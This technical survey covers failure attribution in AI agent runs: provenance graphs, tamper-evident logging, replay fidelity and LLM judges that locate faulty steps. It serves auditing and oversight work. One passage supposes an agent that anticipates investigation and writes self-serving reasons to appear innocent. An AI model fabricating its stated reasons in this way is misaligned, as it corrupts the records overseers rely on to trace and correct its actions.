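Even when it could see everything, the judge named the wrong step in seven runs out of ten. The traces are long, with an average of 25 candidate steps in the 175 that *ReCast* reuses. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs, where accuracy was 8% for decisive steps in the first third of the run and 52% for those in the last third. The main judge was GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken, so the differences between the rows matter more than the percentages. The correct answers came from people reading traces,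 not from interventions, so the scores measure agreement with careful readers.

### A graph of the refund

A pile of saved text is hard to search, so it helps to store the links between items as well. The usual vocabulary for this is PROV, the provenance standard from W3C. According to Dublin Core's *PROV*, a guide to the standard, the group behind it finished its work in 2013, but the specifications remain stable and widely used. PROV describes three kinds of thing:

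- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a message, a payment or one version of a file.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, an organization or running software, so both the shop and its AI agent count.

Four relations do most of the work. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity, an activity *wasAssociatedWith* an agent, and one agent *actedOnBehalfOf* another. In PROV's own notation, the central part of the refund run looks like this:

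```
used(write_conclusion, ticket)
used(write_conclusion, order)
used(write_conclusion, policy_old)
wasGeneratedBy(conclusion, write_conclusion)

used(pay, conclusion)
wasGeneratedBy(refund_200, pay)

wasAssociatedWith(pay, support_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(support_agent, shop, pay)

wasDerivedFrom(policy_current, policy_old,
               [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
```

We query the graph backwards from `refund_200`. It was generated by `pay`, which used `conclusion`. That conclusion was generated by `write_conclusion`, which used the ticket, the order and the old policy. The last line marks the current policy as a revision of the old one. PROV lets a recorder attach a time to each use and each generation, so the query can also check whether the current policy already existed when the agent used the old one. If it did, the agent worked from an outdated document, which makes step 3 a good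 candidate for an intervention. If the shop wrote the new policy later, the agent made no mistake in opening the old one.

The times can also rule out causes. PROV defines usage as the moment an activity begins to use an entity, and before that moment the entity could not have affected the activity. If the agent opened a second angry email only after paying, that email can't have caused the payment.

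PROV's rules for confirming an influence are stricter. The relation *wasDerivedFrom*, which links an entity to one it came from, doesn't hold just because an activity used one entity and produced the other. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the picture doesn't derive from that paint. PROV doesn't specify how to decide when a derivation exists.

An agent that delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome, but PROV doesn't express how much. In W3C's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university, and all of them are responsible in some way.

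### Adding prompts and responses

PROV is a general vocabulary and has no specific types for prompts or calls to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It makes prompts and model responses types of entity, model calls and tool executions types of activity, and AI agents a type of PROV agent. It links each model call to its prompt, its response, and a description of the model that includes its name, provider and temperature. The relation *wasInformedBy* connects a tool execution to any model call it depended on.

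In the refund graph, this would split `pay` into two activities, the model call that wrote the payment request and the tool execution that moved the money, so that the decision to pay is separate from the call that carries it out.

Souza and colleagues built the recording into Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. A developer adds a one-line tag, called a decorator, above the code of each tool. Whenever the tool runs, Flowcept saves its inputs and outputs, and can also save details such as processor use and which machine the tool ran on. The developer also puts a wrapper around the language model, which saves every prompt and response together with the model's settings. Flowcept sends all this to a central database while the work is in progress. Flowcept's *Data Schemas* describes only two types of record: one for a whole workflow and one for each task within it. Identifiers in these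 records preserve the graph's links.

The first version saves only an agent's name and identifier. The model can also hold other details, such as the version of each tool's code. An evaluator would want to know that version if someone had updated the payment tool the day before the overpayment.

The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a physics simulation predicts the results of different settings for the next layer, and an agent using GPT-4o chooses the settings. Each choice is an input to the next, so one bad choice can affect thousands of later layers. The live link between sensors and simulation was still under development, so Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a workflow that imitated the real one. The queries could trace a strange choice back to the prompt, the scores and the original sensor readings, or trace a bad choice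 forward to everything it might have affected. This shows that the graph connects the right records, but the evaluation didn't test whether people using it find the true source of an error.

Such queries can be fast, at least on small graphs. In *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, Aryan and Ekaputra recorded a simple coding agent in PROV form. Their queries for why something happened, why a rule blocked an action, and what later actions touched the same file typically took 13 to 31 milliseconds on graphs of up to 157 kilobytes. For "why" questions, the system follows links from each action to the one just before it. Aryan and Ekaputra call this a causal chain, although it mostly records order. For "what if" questions, the system only lists actions that might be worth replaying.

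### Where to put the recorder

In an instrumented framework, such as Flowcept's decorators and wrappers, the recording code runs inside the agent's own program. This gives the most detail, since the recorder has access to the steps the harness used to build a prompt. But it misses any function the developers forgot to tag, and a fault in the program can affect the recorder too.

Chen and colleagues' program sits between the agent and the model, so the agent's code does not need to change. It records every request in full, including the developer's instructions, and every response. It records tool calls only where it can observe them, and it cannot independently check that a payment went through.

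A tool gateway sits between the agent and its tools. In the refund run, it would record the agent reading the ticket, looking up the order, opening the policy, making the payment and sending the confirmation. It would not record step 4, because writing a sentence calls no tool, or the leftover promise in the instructions. However, it records the request that actually arrived, which may differ from what the agent reports having sent.

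*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission checks also belong at this point, because a tool call is where a model's plan first has an effect outside the model. The paper recommends keeping one graph of who gave authority to whom and another of where information came from and went. The shop's agent had authority to make payments, so the first graph contains nothing unusual, but the second leads back to the old policy.

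Many companies already monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for the resulting data. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation, such as a single call to a model. A shared format lets different tools read the same records, but it doesn't guarantee that the records contain enough information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the type of operation and the provider for every model call. It recommends recording the temperature and the name of the model that answered, which can be more specific than the name requested. For example, a request for "gpt-4" might get an answer from "gpt-4-0613".

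Instructions, messages, model outputs, tool arguments and tool results are not recorded by default, because they are often large and may contain personal data. A company that keeps the defaults would know that its agent called a model four times and a payment tool once, but not what the policy said or how much the agent paid. Developers can choose to record this content, but the recording software may also let them shorten messages, and a run can't be replayed exactly from a shortened prompt. For busy live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span.

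These conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where their status was still "Development", and had made no official release by 21 August. The requirements above come from the version published before the move.

A recorder in front of the model and a gateway in front of the tools would together capture all six steps of the refund. General telemetry could store and connect what they capture, if someone turns on content capture before anything goes wrong.

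### When everything depends on everything

The refund graph above is simplified in that it links the payment only to the conclusion. The ticket, the order and the old policy were still in the context when the model wrote the payment request, so a strict recorder would have to link the payment to them as well.

If every step can see everything before it, a run of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 possible links between steps. That is 15 for the refund run, 1,225 for a run of 50 steps and 19,900 for a run of 200. Counting links from tokens gives far more, since each token in the context could have influenced every later action. Investigators of computer break-ins have a similar problem, which they call dependency explosion. A program that runs for a long time reads many files and writes many others, so every output seems to depend on every earlier input. Sardianos and colleagues consider the problem more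 severe for agents that share a context.

HANSARD reduces the number of links in two stages. First, its recorders divide the context into segments by source. The old policy becomes one segment, the ticket another and the instructions a third, so the graph links segments to actions rather than every token to every action. The recorders attach the source labels outside the agent's control, and nobody can change the labels later.

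HANSARD then narrows down the possible links with three tests, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. It compares the words and meaning of a segment with those of the action.
2. If investigators have access to the model's internals, it estimates how much each segment contributed to the output, for example from the model's attention scores, which show how strongly the model weighted different parts of the text.
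3. It removes the segment, replays the run and checks whether the outcome changes.

Only the third test can support a claim about causes. The other two decide which segments are worth the cost of a replay.

This saves a lot of work, but the quick tests can discard the real cause. The old policy and the payment request both concern refunds for damaged goods, so the tests would probably keep the link between them. A customer's furious tone might also have made the agent more generous, but the tests could discard that link because the angry words don't appear in the payment request. Sardianos and colleagues haven't measured how often this would happen. An evaluator could guard against it by keeping a list of the discarded links and replaying the run with a few of the lowest-scoring segments removed.

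HANSARD also includes what an agent writes about its own reasons in the graph, but gives this text no causal links. If the agent writes "I refunded the full amount because the policy requires it", HANSARD records the statement but does not add a link from the policy to the refund. One reason is that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Sardianos and colleagues also consider an agent that expects an investigation and writes whatever makes it look innocent. Accepting its account as evidence would let the agent shape part of the graph used to investigate it.

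Taken literally, however, this rule removes too much. The sentence in step 4, that a full refund is due, is part of the agent's account of its reasoning, but the model also read it before requesting the payment. The sentence may well have influenced the payment, whether or not it gives the agent's true reasons. A better rule would be to record it as an input to step 5, like any other segment, but not to treat its content as evidence of why the agent acted.

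### Tampering, cost and privacy

A record is less useful in a dispute if one of the parties could have altered it. The usual protection is a chain of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. Each entry's fingerprint covers both the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone later changes 200 euros to 40 in the fifth entry, h₅ and all the fingerprints after it stop matching. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so HANSARD's recorders continuously publish fingerprints in a separate log that accepts only additions.

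Fingerprints protect existing entries but don't reveal missing ones. HANSARD therefore numbers the events on each channel, such as payment calls, so that a deleted event leaves a gap. This works only for channels the recorders watch, and a dishonest recorder could leave out a payment and number the rest without a gap. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no single organization's log can rule this out. Comparing independent records can expose the omission. If the shop's log shows no payment and the payment company's log shows 200 euros, one of them is wrong. PROV can hold both accounts because a set of records can have its own provenance, including who made it and when.

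HANSARD also requires the operator to publish, before the system starts work, a signed list of the channels it records and the ones it knows it doesn't. Investigators can then tell whether missing evidence was removed or never collected.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz likewise want the recorder to be separate from the agent, because an agent that records itself can't prove anything to an outsider. They combine attestation, which provides evidence about the software and configuration that produced a record, with a public log, which proves that the record existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since. Neither helps if a payment service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude to deceive the auditor.

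Storage needs grow quickly when the recorder saves the full input to every model call. If a run has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the context, the run contains 100,000 tokens of text, but the inputs add up to about 2.5 million because each call sends the earlier text again. The recorder can avoid most of this duplication by saving every message once and listing which messages went into each call and in what order. It still has to save any summaries or cuts the harness made, since the model received those instead of the originals. Separate recorders at every point also slow the agent down, and Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether they would be practical in a busy live system.

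The details that make a trace useful also make it sensitive. A customer's ticket may contain a name, an address and a complaint about a family member, and the agent's record would include all of it. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using public test tasks and a browser with no personal history, which a shop can't do when it serves real customers.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest publishing only a hash of each conversation and keeping the text elsewhere under restricted access. The published entry still reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time, and the identifiers that connect one service's records to another's can reveal which services a person uses. Their draft therefore allows identifiers to be encrypted or to differ for each service.

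HANSARD keeps fingerprints for years and lets operators delete the content sooner, although Sardianos and colleagues consider the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for some logs short compared with how long many lawsuits last. Early deletion protects customers but limits later tests. A fingerprint can confirm that a surviving copy of the old policy is genuine, but if the shop has deleted every copy, nobody can rerun the agent with that policy.

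## Restoring a recorded state

An evaluator who has a copy of the old policy and a full record of the run can try to return the refund agent to the moment before step 3, give it the current policy and let it continue. The environment, the running process and the history that the agent can see then have to be as they were at that moment.

The history is usually the easiest to restore, because a good trace contains the exact text that went to the model. The environment needs more care, because if the evaluator forgets to undo the original payment, the payment tool may reject a second refund on the same order. The new policy will then seem to have prevented an overpayment even though it had no effect.

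Process state is easier to miss. It includes open files and connections, values programs keep in memory, and the position in any random number sequence. A random number generator turns a seed into a fixed sequence, and each draw uses up the next number. If a simulated payment tool fails at random one time in twenty, whether the next call fails depends on how many numbers the run has already used. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the generators' states in its snapshots, along with tool counters and the identity of the search index.

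### Copying the state or repeating the actions

A snapshot is a copy of the state at one moment. Re-execution instead starts from the initial state and repeats the recorded actions without having the model choose them again.

Snapshots save time in long runs. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves and restores the isolated environments in which agents run code in milliseconds, while re-execution takes longer with every extra step. But a snapshot can leave out part of the state, such as a program's memory, which then no longer matches the restored files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had this problem with AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps for testing agents. Copying the old database files back had no effect and gave no error message. They also had to clear the databases the program held in memory.

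Re-execution rebuilds hidden state as a by-product, provided that the same actions always have the same effects. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out more detailed conditions. The task, code and settings must stay the same, the system's own steps must be deterministic, and the record must contain everything from outside that affected the run. The replay must also check each request against the record before returning the recorded answer. The model need not be deterministic, since its earlier answers come from the record.

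*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses re-execution to test whether models can repair failed runs with a single action. Before changing anything, the software repeats every recorded action up to the chosen step and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte. Comparing only the lists of actions would be a weaker check, because the same actions can lead to different states.

Regenerating the earlier steps may not reproduce them, even with the same seeds. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), a network error cut short one of 192 simulated episodes. The researchers reran it with the same seeds, but the new run differed from the old one even before the point where the error had occurred. They used the whole new run instead of attaching its ending to the old beginning.

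### Tools that move real money

Repeating step 5 with the real payment service would send another 200 euros. An evaluator can avoid this by returning recorded results, or by running the tool in a simulation or an isolated test system.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets a developer choose which model and tool calls to answer from the record and which to run live. In one of its six example failures, an agent handling a request for about $1,000 of stock sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer has to run the order tool live to find out whether a new limit would have stopped the sale. When Chawla and Koul answered every call from the record, their test rejected both the faulty tool and the corrected one in all six cases, because the tool's code never ran.

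Recorded results therefore work well before the step under test but often fail after it. After reading the current policy, the refund agent might check whether a replacement lamp is in stock, which it never did in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit rule for calls that have no recorded result. A simulated tool can answer them, but the result then depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real service. Canale and Soulis simulated a whole back office with refunds, emails and inventory, and Shah also used only simulated tools.

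The evaluator should also check that a changed result reaches the agent. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, has an experimental intervention mode in which replacing a model's response affects the rerun, but replacing a tool's result changes only the saved output. An evaluator who used it to replace a tool's result with the current policy would learn nothing about the policy's effect.

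### Why hosted models vary at temperature zero

A hosted model can act differently even after a perfect restoration. Traffic on the provider's servers changes the size of each batch of requests, which can change the rounding in the model's calculations. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on how the numbers are grouped. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, since each 4 is lost to rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the software may group them differently in a larger batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference in rounding can change which one ranks higher.

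Setting the temperature to zero may not make an agent more consistent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 60,000 runs of coding agents. The variation in one agent's success rate between repeated evaluations rose from 0.7% to 1.2% when the temperature was lowered from 0.6 to zero.

Running the model on one's own machine, one request at a time and with a fixed seed, removes the effect of other customers' traffic. Shah found that a model run this way replayed exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced all 34 calls on a system they controlled but none of four on a hosted one, despite sending identical requests and seeds. Four calls is a small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

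Providers can also make the model's arithmetic independent of the batch (batch-invariant computation). This requires new kernels, the low-level routines that run on the graphics chips. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab's kernels gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs but processed about 61.5% less text in the same time. Engineers on SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, later cut that loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing determinism could slow a whole batch by 56%. It proposes generating text the fast way, then checking it and redoing any part that fails the check.

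The overhead may be falling. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead, and *Vosti* (2026) lists several production systems that now offer related modes. Two other methods avoid rewriting most of the kernels. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a constant shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout for the request that must be reproducible.

All of this helps only if the original run used the same mode. If the shop's agent ran on ordinary kernels, batch-invariant replays will match each other but may still differ from the run in which the agent overpaid.

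### Exact replay and replay with the same probabilities

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish two standards of replay. An exact replay, given the same actions and random numbers, produces a continuation that matches the original bit for bit. A replay is equal in distribution if each possible continuation is as likely as it would have been from the original state, even though individual continuations differ.

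The claim "with the current policy and the same random numbers, this run would have ended in a 40-euro refund" requires exact replay. Even then it is hard to support, because once the agent reads a different policy, the same random numbers are used to select from different words. Shah does not solve the problem of matching randomness across contexts that diverge in this way. The claim "the old policy raises the chance of overpayment from 5% to 90%" requires only equality in distribution and enough repetitions. Shah's point of commitment and Shen and colleagues' losses at each step are also claims about probabilities.

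Meng and colleagues use the second standard. They restore a snapshot twice, run the original action in one copy and an alternative in the other, and let the same agent finish both. Fresh random numbers keep the probabilities right. If both copies use the same random numbers, the average difference between their scores Y⁺ and Y⁻ stays the same, but its variance becomes

Var(Y⁺ − Y⁻) = Var(Y⁺) + Var(Y⁻) − 2 Cov(Y⁺, Y⁻)

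so fewer repetitions are enough when the two scores tend to rise and fall together. In their training experiments, the benefit was small. Independent random numbers lowered the final score by only 0.16 points.

They also prove that if imperfect restoration changes no event's probability by more than δ, each measured success rate is off by at most δ, and the difference between two rates by at most 2δ. If δ is 0.05, the error in the difference is at most 0.10. An effect of 0.85 from the old policy would still be large after allowing for this error, but the effect of 0.02 at step 5 could be entirely an artifact.

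### Identical snapshots that replayed differently

In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp published an experiment on whether identical snapshots lead to identical continuations. They used AgentCE-Bench, an environment whose tasks involve filling hidden slots in a grid, and wrote their own software to save and restore its state. They replaced the agent with a fixed program containing the right answers, so no model could add variation. The program retried failed tool calls, making up to ten attempts per slot.

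The snapshots looked reliable when random tool failures were turned off. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored each of 108 different states five times, and the hashes of the results always matched. They also made 45 small changes on purpose, and the hashes detected all of them.

They then made 5% or 20% of tool calls fail at random and tested 24 states, one for each combination of six subject areas, two task sizes, and two points in each task. Without fixed seeds, five restorations of the same snapshot disagreed in 17 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 22 at the 20% rate, although their hashes were identical.

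In a second version, they gave each state its own seed and compared the restored runs with the live run:

| Comparison | States that differed, 5% failures | States that differed, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| New run from the start with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored in a process with the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
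| Snapshot restored with the position of the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Five restored copies compared with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots did not include the position in the random stream. The live run had already used part of its sequence by the time of the snapshot, but each restored process started again from the beginning. The five copies therefore agreed with each other, but they matched the live run about as often as unrelated random sequences would have, even though they used the right seed.

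The final grade did not differ in any condition, because the program kept retrying until it succeeded. Comparing only grades would therefore have made every restoration look perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp disclose that they added the five-copy comparison and the separate seeds after seeing earlier results. With one seed for all 24 states, the snapshots differed from the live run even more often, in 18 and 24 states.

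Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found similar problems in records of real agents. They re-executed the recorded code of all 71 failed runs in an old AppWorld collection, first with the settings rebuilt as well as possible, then with the random number generator also reset before every interaction. The number of successful restorations depended heavily on what had to match:

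| What had to match | Settings rebuilt | Generator also reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

One run did not finish within the time limit. Most mismatches in the printed text, such as different expiry times on login tokens, did not affect the final state. But in four runs, the text and test results matched while the database contents did not.

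Restorations with matching databases could still behave differently. In one case, two restorations passed every check but held different login tokens in memory. Liu and Lu ran the same short program in both. The program logged out and then used the first token from the run to request a change to the playlist data. One restoration accepted the request and the other rejected it.

### Measuring a replay certificate

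Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure to publish a replay certificate, a measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run. None of the replay methods they reviewed reports one, including Shah's. For exact replay, an evaluator could measure it like this:

1. Choose the states to test, a fixed way of continuing from them, and the agreement rate that will count as good enough.
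2. Continue each run without restoring or editing anything. If the live run is no longer available, rebuild the state by repeating its actions.
3. Restore the saved state separately, continue in the same way with the same random numbers, and compare every result as well as the final state.
4. Make small deliberate changes to some restored states to check that the comparison detects them.
5. Report the agreement rate, counting restorations that crashed or never finished.

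An evaluator who compared restored copies only with one another would miss the fault in the 24 states. For claims about probabilities, the evaluator instead repeats the restored and reference continuations many times and checks that a named measure, such as the rate of overpayment, differs between the two by less than a margin fixed in advance. The later experiment can then compare the agent's chosen action with a placebo replay of the original action. Either kind of certificate applies only to the model, provider and environment tested.

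The number of tests also affects how tightly the mismatch rate can be bounded. If n randomly chosen restorations show no mismatch, the true mismatch rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. This limit is about 12% for 24 restorations, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Meng and colleagues found no mismatches in 20,480 restorations on one set of questions and 19,456 on another, so both limits are below 0.02%. But they checked only the saved fields and the next result, so they could miss a difference that appears several steps later.

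### Whether small errors change what an agent does

Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such errors change the behavior of a model-controlled agent, and Liu and Lu's replays also used fixed code. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, gives some reason to expect an effect. It describes how small random differences when an agent decides, for example, whether to retry a failed operation lead to very different runs. The fixed program in the 24-state experiment always retried, but the refund agent might pass the customer to a human after one failed payment.

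A wrong position in the random stream may do no harm to claims about probabilities if each continuation gets fresh random numbers. The danger is greater when every replay restarts from the same seed, because a hundred replays may then repeat much the same sequence of tool failures and make the evaluator too confident in the result. To measure the effect, researchers could restore the same agent many times with and without the saved stream position and compare how often it overpays.

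## Picking out suspect steps by reading the trace

Replaying every step of a run can take a lot of compute. If a run has 50 steps and an evaluator wants 20 continuations from each, the agent has to finish the task 1,000 times. Reading the trace first can narrow the search to a few steps worth testing. People read long traces slowly, so researchers usually give the job to a language model, called a judge.

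### Three ways to ask a judge

Zhang and colleagues, who collected the Who&When failure logs, tried three procedures in 2025:

- All at once: the judge reads the task and the whole log, then names the responsible agent and step.
- Step by step: the judge reads one more step at a time and answers whether it contains a mistake. The first "yes" ends the search.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step remains.

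Finding the mistake in a 64-step log takes six questions by binary search and up to 64 by checking each step in turn. Checking each step in turn also gives the judge many chances to stop too early. If the judge wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps and the real mistake is at step 50, it gets past the first 49 steps only 8% of the time.

To score the judges, Zhang and colleagues needed correct answers for 184 failures. Of these, 126 came from teams of agents assembled by a program, with logs of at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, with logs of up to 130 steps. Three experts divided the logs among themselves and marked the responsible agent, the step, the reason, and whether they were certain. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's labels. The work took 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure. The experts looked for the earliest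 mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure, but they judged this by reading the logs, without rerunning anything.

The judge was GPT-4o. These are its average scores over short and long logs, with and without access to the correct answer to the task:

| Procedure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
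| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best scores, 53.5% and 14.2%, came from different procedures. Reading everything at once helped the judge decide which agent was at fault, but it found the exact step less often than random guessing did. On the longest logs, with 93 or more steps, all three procedures almost never found the exact step.

However, the judge often came close to the labeled step. On the Magentic-One logs, it was within five steps 43% of the time when it read the whole log at once, and 34% when it went step by step. Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods, first asking the judge which agent was responsible and then checking only that agent's steps. This raised the exact-step score on these logs to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as much text as reading the log once.

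### Newer models on the same logs

Judges have improved a lot since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step in 52.4% of short Who&When logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of long ones. The best scores in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were 25.5% on the short logs and 8.8% on the long ones.

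The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Zheng and colleagues' percentages correspond to 33 of 63 short logs and 11 of 28 long ones, so they tested on about half the collection. With only 28 long logs, the 95% confidence interval around 39.3% runs from about 24% to 58%. Those 28 logs average 29 steps, while Naagarajan and Streif count an average of 52 across all 58 long logs, so Zheng and colleagues' test may have been easier.

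Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, give a cleaner comparison because they reran the three original procedures on all 184 logs with three recent models. Binary search found the exact step in 32% to 38% of logs, compared with 22% to 27% for going step by step and 15% to 18% for reading the whole log at once. The choice of procedure therefore still matters a lot, even with much stronger models.

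Allowing an error of one step raised the all-at-once score to about 46%, possibly because a mistake can span two neighboring steps. In the refund run, a judge and an annotator might notice the same problem but blame different steps. The judge might choose step 4, where the agent wrote that a full refund was due, and the annotator step 3, where it opened the old policy.

### Following an error through the log

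A long log mixes several lines of work, so the step that supplied a wrong number may be far from the step that used it. Some methods therefore have a model work out which steps used which earlier results before it looks for the mistake.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, a method that divides a log into subtasks and links the steps within and between them. For each subtask, a model writes down the goal, the conditions that had to hold beforehand, the evidence to check, and the criteria for accepting the result. CHIEF then works backwards from the last subtask, looking for subtasks that did not meet their criteria and for suspect agents and steps within them.

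The last stage tries to separate the origin of an error from its consequences. CHIEF attributes the error to a step that produced a bad output from sound inputs, and searches further upstream if the inputs were already bad. When agents get stuck in a loop, it attributes the error to the planner if the planner kept giving the same instruction despite errors, and to the agent carrying out the plan if that agent kept failing at sensible new instructions. It also discards mistakes that the system later corrected.

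DeFA, from Deng and colleagues, follows a similar idea. The whole procedure is as follows, with the refund run as an example:

1. Shorten any oversized steps while keeping their facts, their numbering and the name of the agent that acted.
2. Have a model work out the log's conventions, such as which message answers which tool request. An ordinary program then uses these rules to link the steps. In the refund run, it would link the request for a policy to the document that came back.
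3. Divide a long log into segments, keeping linked steps together where possible, and summarize each segment. From here on, the model sees one segment in full alongside summaries of all the others.
4. Have the model add links for the use of earlier content, with a note on what each step took from an earlier one. The conclusion in step 4 used the old policy from step 3, and the payment in step 5 used the conclusion.
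5. Compare every step with the requirements of the task and list the suspects, with reasons. Steps 3, 4 and 5 would probably all make the list.
6. Trace where each suspect's error came from and what later steps did with it. Add any new steps that this turns up. Here the path is 3 → 4 → 5.
7. Have the model compare the steps on these paths. For each plausible origin, it considers whether a correct action was possible at that point and whether the run would then have succeeded. If several steps qualify, it chooses the one that explains the failure most directly.

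In one Who&When log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, a second agent compared the table with another ranking but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was in tenth place, and counted the film below it instead. The final answer, at step 19, was five shared films instead of six. DeFA traced the table from step 12 through step 16 to the answer and identified step 16 as the mistake, as the annotators had.

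With the model GLM-5.2 as judge, DeFA found the labeled step in 52.7% of the 184 logs, compared with 43.5% for the best of seven other methods. Following the errors forward seems to help, since the score fell to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues gave the final judge the same steps without the links between them. Long logs remain difficult. DeFA found the labeled step in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

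The last instruction in step 7 can conflict with the definition DeFA is supposed to apply, which picks the earliest qualifying step. For the refund, the earliest qualifying step is step 3, but a judge could reasonably think the payment itself explains the loss most directly.

Both methods also answer their "what if" questions by reading the trace. CHIEF's last stage is called counterfactual attribution, but it doesn't rerun the agent, and if the model infers a false link, the whole search can go wrong. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, CHIEF scored 52.0% on short logs and 29.3% on long ones when given the correct answer to the task. FAMAS, which runs the same task repeatedly and looks for steps that tend to accompany failure, scored 41.4% on the long logs but used almost eight times as many tokens as CHIEF.

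### Ranking steps for replay without running any

If a judge picks only one step and a replay shows that the step wasn't decisive, the evaluator has no other candidate to test. BranchPoint-Latent (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026, *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*) ranks all the events in a trace by how important a replay would probably show them to be.

Cha and colleagues built training data by removing one event at a time from many traces, replaying the rest, and measuring how much the outcome and later events changed. They then trained a predictor on 13 features that a program can calculate without a replay. These include how central an event is in the graph of links, whether later steps reuse what it wrote to memory, how new its content is, and how uncertain the agent seemed. For a new trace, the predictor uses only these features, which take milliseconds to compute.

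Their first predictor added up the features with fixed weights. It worked poorly when the importance of one feature depended on another. For example, the events that mattered in traces from a programming task were often tool calls with few links, so a high weight on central events pushed them down the ranking. The second predictor combined many small decision trees, which could treat such traces differently. On kinds of trace absent from its training data, its top five choices included 93% of the events they should have, compared with 73% for the fixed weights.

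This is easier than finding one decisive step, because about 42% of the events in the data counted as important. Even five random choices scored 45%. An important event is also not necessarily a mistake. If someone removed the order lookup from the refund run, the agent might be unable to pay, so step 2 would rank highly even though the agent did nothing wrong there. A judge's list of suspected errors could complement BranchPoint-Latent's ranking of events by influence.

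### Reading the judge's activations

A judge's answer may not use everything that the model has computed about the log. Zheng and colleagues looked for further information in its activations, the internal numbers that a model calculates as it reads. They used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that gives each step the score

s(x) = w · x̂ + b

where x̂ contains the activations at the last token of the step, rescaled to a common range, and w and b are numbers learned from logs with known answers. The probe names the step with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change.

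Zheng and colleagues trained probes at two places in every layer of seven small open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. On short logs, the probes found the labeled step 37% to 48% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for the best of three ways of prompting the same models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 47.6% for the probes and 14.3% for prompting. On long logs, the probes found the step 18% to 29% of the time, compared with 4% to 18% for prompting.

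They conclude that the models contain information about the faulty step that doesn't reach their answers. This may be true, but the comparison favors the probes, which learned from labeled examples that the prompted models never saw. A probe can learn where annotators usually place the label, or what wording tends to occur there. Naagarajan and Streif report that always naming the second step is right 26% of the time on the full set of short logs. That beats every prompted score from the seven models, though not the probes. Trying dozens of places in a model also makes a lucky result more likely when the test has only 28 long logs, unless the researchers choose the place in advance.

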